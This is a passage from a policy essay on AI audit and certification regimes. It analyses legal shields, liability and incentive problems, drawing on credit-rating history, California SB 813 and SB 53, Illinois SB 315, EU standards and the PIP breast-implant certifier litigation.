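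Such inspections would be harder for AI developers than they were for nuclear operators, which in the 1980s mostly sold electricity in separate territories and lost little by sharing what they knew. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. They might accept inspectors from an independent body instead, but would probably insist on keeping the ratings private, so buyers still couldn't use them to choose between developers.

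## Legal benefits and duties attached to certification

Buyers and insurers reward a certificate only if they think it is informative, but legal benefits can make a certificate worth buying even if nobody trusts it. Suppose a certificate costs $500,000 and protects its holder from lawsuits that would cost $5 million on average. A developer gains an average of $4.5 million by buying it, even if every customer ignores it. The certifier can therefore sell certificates without a reputation for accuracy, as long as the government keeps recognising them.

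### Credit ratings as regulatory licences

The legal scholar Frank Partnoy made this argument about credit ratings in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999). American regulators had written ratings into their rules since the 1930s, for instance to bar banks from buying low-rated bonds. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission began to recognise particular agencies, whose ratings then affected how much capital a broker had to hold. A company with a high rating from a recognised agency could sell its bonds to investors who would otherwise face restrictions or extra costs for buying them.

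Partnoy said the agencies were selling a "regulatory license", a right to lighter regulation. He used the idea to explain why they prospered even though he thought their ratings added little to what market prices already showed.

In *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (2010), Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan separated the legal value of a rating from the value of its information. They studied DBRS, a Canadian agency that had been rating companies for years before the SEC recognised it in 2003. Recognition did not change the information in its ratings, but borrowing costs then fell for companies that DBRS rated more highly than its rivals did, by about 0.39 percentage points for each step of difference. Recognition may also have led some investors to trust DBRS more, so the legal benefit need not explain the whole fall.

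### When a legal benefit improves ratings

In *Rating agencies in the face of regulation* (2013), Christian Opp, Marcus Opp and Milton Harris model an agency that chooses how much to spend on investigating the companies it rates. In their model, a modest legal advantage for highly rated securities can make ratings either more or less informative. If the advantage is large enough, the agency stops investigating and sells high ratings for their regulatory value. In both cases, the number of highly rated securities rises.

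An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 70 of 100 AI developers are sound. A certifier can inspect them thoroughly for $38,000 each and make no mistakes, inspect them quickly for $10,000 each and misjudge 20% of the sound developers and 20% of the unsound ones, or pass everyone without an inspection. Buyers pay a certificate holder an extra $3,000 for each percentage point by which a holder's chance of being sound exceeds 70%. The certifier charges holders the full value of the certificate, including any legal benefit.

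| Legal benefit per certificate | Profit from thorough inspection | Profit from quick inspection | Profit from passing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.50 million | $2.78 million | $0 |
| $50,000 | $6.00 million | $5.88 million | $5.00 million |
| $100,000 | $9.50 million | $8.98 million | $10.00 million |

Without a legal benefit, the certifier does quick inspections. A benefit of $50,000 makes thorough inspection more profitable, because it produces 70 certificates rather than 62. Quick inspection produces fewer because it wrongly fails 14 sound developers and wrongly passes only six unsound ones. At $100,000, the certifier earns most by selling a certificate to all 100 developers, so buyers can no longer use certificates to distinguish sound developers from unsound ones.

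The result depends on how many developers are sound. If only 30 were, thorough inspection would produce 30 certificates and quick inspection 38, so even a small legal benefit would favour quick inspection. A legislator who doesn't know this number can't be sure that a small benefit will help.

Congress responded to the financial crisis by withdrawing the legal benefits that federal rules attached to credit ratings. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered agencies to remove references to ratings from their rules and use other measures of creditworthiness. Banks, for example, now have to judge for themselves whether a bond's issuer can meet its commitments. This burdens small banks that once looked up a letter grade and now have to do their own analysis or pay for somebody else's. The change did not cover state insurance rules or private contracts, many of which still rely on ratings.

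### The legal shield in California's first draft

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in the California legislature in February 2025. Under the original bill, the state's attorney general would designate private certifiers, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, for three years at a time. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, its developer would have an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even when the plaintiff can prove that the defendant was careless. The defence would not apply to claims of intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield" and advised companies to include certification in their legal defence planning.

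Supporters hoped the shield would persuade developers to accept outside inspection without the state forcing them. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a group of academics and civil society experts argued that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies, but that independent experts could keep standards up to date. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the predictability of a voluntary scheme but urged caution about who would do the certifying. An inspection can produce a written list of faults that a plaintiff might later use, so even a careful developer may want legal protection before inviting inspectors in.

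The committee's staff objected that a certified developer would have little financial reason to look for new risks or do more than the certifier required. The shield also covered companies that used a certified model. In one of the staff's examples, a company notices serious faults in its certified self-driving software but sends the cars out anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The family could not sue either the company or the developer for negligence. Companies would also have a reason not to investigate a certified product, since a fault they didn't know about couldn't make their conduct intentional.

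The certifiers also faced few checks. They would compete for clients, which the staff thought could push them to keep lowering their standards, and the worst penalty they faced was losing their designation. Each applicant to become a certifier would audit its own independence from the industry, and the attorney general could not modify its plan. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier itself and thought only a handful of organisations would qualify.

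The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent people bringing such claims, argued that the shield was unnecessary because a developer can already tell a court that it followed a good safety standard, and the court can accept this as evidence of reasonable care. If that is right, the shield changes the outcome mainly when a developer has met the certifier's standard but a court would still find it careless. Defenders of the shield could reply that courts judge with hindsight and that winning a long lawsuit is expensive. These are real problems, but a rule that only made certification easier to use as evidence would reduce them without protecting careless developers.

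### How much each version would be worth

By the committee's hearing on 29 April 2025, McNerney had agreed to replace the bill's defence with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that a certified developer had taken due care unless the evidence showed otherwise. The presumption covered only developers, not companies using their models.

The next table compares the versions for a developer with a 1% chance a year of losing a $500 million lawsuit, an expected cost of $5 million a year. Suppose the presumption would cut the chance of losing by a quarter, and the weaker clause that California eventually enacted would cut it by 2%. The last column shows how much the developer would save in legal costs by halving the risk with a safeguard that the certifier doesn't require.

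| Version | Expected legal cost after certification or audit | Legal value of the certificate or audit | Saving from the extra safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No legal benefit | $5 million | $0 | $2.5 million |
| Original defence | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| Rebuttable presumption | $3.75 million | $1.25 million | $1.88 million |
| Enacted clause | $4.9 million | $0.1 million | $2.45 million |

If the safeguard cost $1.5 million, the developer would add it in every case except under the original defence. That defence would have made safety depend almost entirely on how strict the certifier was. The presumption leaves the developer with a reason to improve, but a certificate could still cost less than $1.25 million, so some developers would buy one for its legal value alone. Under the enacted clause, developers would need some other reason to buy an audit.

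### From the presumption to the law of September 2026

A Senate committee held back the bill in May 2025, and the Senate passed a rewritten version in January 2026 by 31 votes to seven, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813* (2026). The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the rewrite dropped the presumption, put a new state commission in charge and renamed the certifiers "independent verification organisations" (IVOs).

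By June, the bill also had two tiers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) explains that a minimum standard would have covered compliance with state law, while an advanced standard would have recognised systems that substantially exceeded it. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, liked the tiers because they gave better developers a credible way to show they had done more. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a seven-person commission could not have enough expertise to set standards for everything from hospitals to power grids.

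Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, after legislators had removed the commission and both tiers. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which settles several questions:

- *Who designates IVOs?* The state's Government Operations Agency. It must consider their technical expertise and independence, among other criteria.
- *By when?* The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria and the procedures for suspending an IVO. The law sets no date for the first designation.
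- *What may an IVO do?* It may assess the risks of AI models and carry out audits for companies that want them. No company has to hire one.
- *Does any liability protection remain?* No. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

The clause about evidence refers to whether an audit took place, not how well the developer did in it. A developer could presumably present the audit as a sign of care, while a plaintiff could point to faults that the auditor found and the developer ignored. Failing to meet a standard identified under the law does not by itself make a developer liable.

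The law lets IVOs charge the companies they assess market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the result. An IVO therefore cannot be paid for a favourable verdict, but it may still hope that one will bring repeat business.

The law also doesn't create a certificate or grade. Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding and governance, but it doesn't have to include its verdicts on particular developers. The agency must also publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. According to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the law takes effect on 1 January, so as of December 2026 there are no IVOs.

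### Other ways to give an audit legal effect

Governments have tried alternatives to a legal shield, such as requiring audits, regulating who may conduct them, and making it easier for a company that follows a standard to show that it has complied with the law.

| Scheme | Legal effect | Date |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | An audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit | Rules for IVOs due by 1 January 2028 |
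| California AB 1405 | Auditors need to register before checking compliance with state law | 1 January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The largest developers need an independent audit every year | 1 January 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories can use it to show that they meet their legal duties | Published in July 2025 |
| EU harmonised standards | Following one creates a presumption of conformity | Once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal |
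| White House accord | None | Signed on 29 September 2026 |

**California's auditor registry.** Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day as SB 813. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of compliance with California's AI rules must first register. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not assess their own work or have business interests that would impair their independence, and they must tell the client what they could not examine. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors from the registry.

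Some of these rules are weaker than in earlier drafts. One draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the enacted law only bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting one during the audit. To register, an auditor must describe its methods and list any accreditations it holds, but it does not have to pass a competence exam. It must then display its registration number in its advertising, and customers could mistake the number for a mark of approval despite the state's disclaimer.

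The registry may get little use at first. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, California had not enacted any requirement for independent audits of AI systems as of July 2026, although legislators had put one in several bills and later removed it. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, told MLex (2026) that the two new laws were a first step and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

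**Illinois's yearly audits.** Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), from the law firm Hunton, the audit duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor each year to check compliance. The audits begin a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Skadden.

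The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs. Its report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and disclose the auditor's conflicts of interest. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) explains that the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency receive the full report, while the public gets a redacted summary.

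Every large developer needs the audit, so passing it brings no special reward, which avoids the simplest form of Partnoy's problem. But the developer chooses and pays its auditor, so it still has some reason to look for a lenient auditor. The state has access to the full report, which makes a careless audit riskier than if only the client saw it.

TechNet, a group representing technology companies, objected that Illinois was asking private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work, as CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reported. Firms exist that can do such audits, but the law requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards",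 and AI auditing has few of those. The law also doesn't specify an assurance level, so two auditors could reasonably disagree about how deeply to look.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. On the day the House passed it, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to fit the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The most heavily regulated developers may prefer one demanding set of rules to several inconsistent ones. A shared audit duty also stops careless rivals from saving money by refusing audits.

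The EU's AI Act places safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. A developer that signs can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, and the European Commission can take the developer's commitments into account when setting a fine. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the same duties.

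A harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, has a stronger effect than the Code. Once the EU has cited the standard in the Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law (a "presumption of conformity"), and a regulator who disagrees has to show why. The presumption covers only the duties that the standard addresses. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create this presumption, because that standard was not written for the AI Act.

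The presumption resembles California's abandoned one, but it helps a company show a regulator that it has met its duties under the AI Act and doesn't stop an injured person from suing. A weak standard could still make compliance too easy, and companies take part in writing the standards. The EU keeps some control because the Commission decides whether to cite a standard and can later withdraw the citation.

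Linking legal duties to standards also delays the duties when the standards are late. The Commission gave the lack of standards as a reason when it proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The resulting law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved those duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

**The White House accord.** President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies therefore gain no legal protection by hiring an auditor and face no penalty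 under the accord if they don't. A company that falsely told customers it had passed such an audit could still face a deception case, as TRUSTe did over its privacy seals.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a more demanding proposal, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, a federal centre would license verification organisations to check the largest developers twice a year. These organisations would assess both whether a developer's safety framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it. Illinois's audits focus mainly on the second question.

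### How fines can reward vague promises

A law can also discourage developers from making promises that outsiders could check. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for each violation.

Suppose two developers each release a model whose filters block 93% of dangerous requests. One had promised in its framework not to release any model until outside testers confirmed a rate of at least 95%. The other had promised "safeguards appropriate to the level of risk". The first has broken its framework and could be fined. The second probably hasn't, although its model is no safer. A lawyer advising both companies would therefore have reason to recommend the second wording for their next frameworks.

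Outside raters such as SaferAI push in the opposite direction by scoring firm promises higher than loose ones. Which pressure has more influence depends on how much harm each could do to the developer. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of revenue, so the fine alone is unlikely to determine its policy. The developer would probably worry more about the publicity from an official finding that it broke its safety promises. Several violations could also bring several fines.

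Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because competition could also explain the change.

SB 53 puts some limits on how vague a framework can be. The framework must cover certain subjects, such as how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But developers can still choose their own danger thresholds and justify a weaker promise by citing their rivals.

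Illinois could make the problem worse by giving developers more reason to be vague. Its penalties go up to $3 million per violation, and an auditor will check every year for departures from each developer's framework, which are easiest to find when the promises are precise. A legislature could reduce this effect by requiring each framework to contain measurable limits and fining developers that leave them out. It would still have to decide how strict the limits should be, or developers could write precise limits that are easy to meet.

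An earlier version of SB 53 required a yearly independent audit of whether developers followed their own frameworks, but legislators removed this requirement before passage. Without an audit, the attorney general may never learn that a developer has broken a promise about its internal tests.

### Whether certifiers should pay for their mistakes

Certifiers can also have legal duties. An auditor that had to compensate people harmed by a model it wrongly passed would have a reason to be strict, even with its most important client. The best-known European test of this idea involves breast implants.

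Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved PIP's quality system, which allowed PIP to put the European CE mark on its implants. TÜV inspected PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and PIP hid the evidence beforehand. By the time French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received PIP implants. PIP soon became insolvent, so many of the women sought compensation from TÜV.

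Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sought €40,000 from their certifier, TÜV. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in her case in February 2017 that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test implants or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a product might not meet the requirements, it had to take all necessary steps to find out. The court left it to each country's law to decide when a certifier that failed in these duties must pay patients. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim that June because nothing showed that TÜV had such evidence.

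In 2020, the same German court ruled in a health insurer's case that patients could in principle claim against a certifier that had breached its duties. It sent the case back to a lower court to establish the facts.

In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015, but the country's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. A Paris appeal court then found TÜV negligent in May 2021, and litigation over compensation continued after that.

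TÜV maintained throughout that PIP had deceived it too, so the disagreement was largely about how suspicious a certifier has to be. AI auditors could face the same dispute, because at the lower Assurance Levels they take much of what a developer says on trust. An auditor that had promised only a few weeks of testing could argue that it never agreed to look for hidden models. Its defence would be stronger if it had stated that limit in its report.

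### Why liability may drive certifiers away

Suppose an auditor charges $500,000 to inspect a developer and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a fault that causes $1 billion of damage. If the auditor had to pay for all the damage, its expected cost would be $1 million, and it would refuse the job unless it could charge far more. An auditor with few assets might accept anyway, knowing that it would go bankrupt before paying most of the damages.

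If the auditor's liability were capped at $100 million, its expected cost would be $100,000 and it could take the job. It would also gain by spending another $30,000 on tests that halved its chance of missing the fault, since this would reduce its expected cost by $50,000. But victims could recover at most a tenth of their losses from the auditor. Alternatively, auditors could be liable only for negligence, as in the PIP cases. This would protect careful auditors, provided that courts and auditors agreed in advance on what careful work involved.

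The Dodd-Frank Act led certifiers to refuse work. Besides removing ratings from federal rules, it made rating agencies liable as experts for ratings printed in the documents used to sell securities. In July 2010 the agencies refused permission to print them. SEC rules required those ratings in the documents for many securities backed by loans, so Ford's lending arm and others could not sell these securities publicly. Within days the SEC temporarily let Ford leave the ratings out, and later that year it extended the exception indefinitely.

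Credit rating agencies that kept working after the Dodd-Frank Act seem to have become stricter without becoming more accurate. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on credit ratings* (2015), by Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang, compared ratings of company bonds before and after the Act. It found that ratings fell, false warnings about companies that did not default increased, and downgrades gave investors less information. Greater liability may not have been the cause, because the Act made several changes at once and the paper's explanation was that agencies were protecting their reputations. But an AI auditor that feared lawsuits could protect itself in the same way, by failing sound developers along with unsound ones.

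Losing auditors would be especially serious in AI, where they are already scarce. From 2028, a large developer in Illinois could be legally required to have an audit that no competent firm was willing to perform. SB 813 does not specify when an IVO must compensate injured people, which leaves the question to general negligence law.

After the PIP scandal, the EU tightened its rules for medical certifiers rather than making them liable for every fault. Certifiers must now inspect each manufacturer without notice at least once every five years, a check that might have exposed PIP. They also had to reapply for approval under the new rules, and too few qualified in time to check all the devices that needed new certificates. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines by several years, partly to stop hospitals from running out of equipment.
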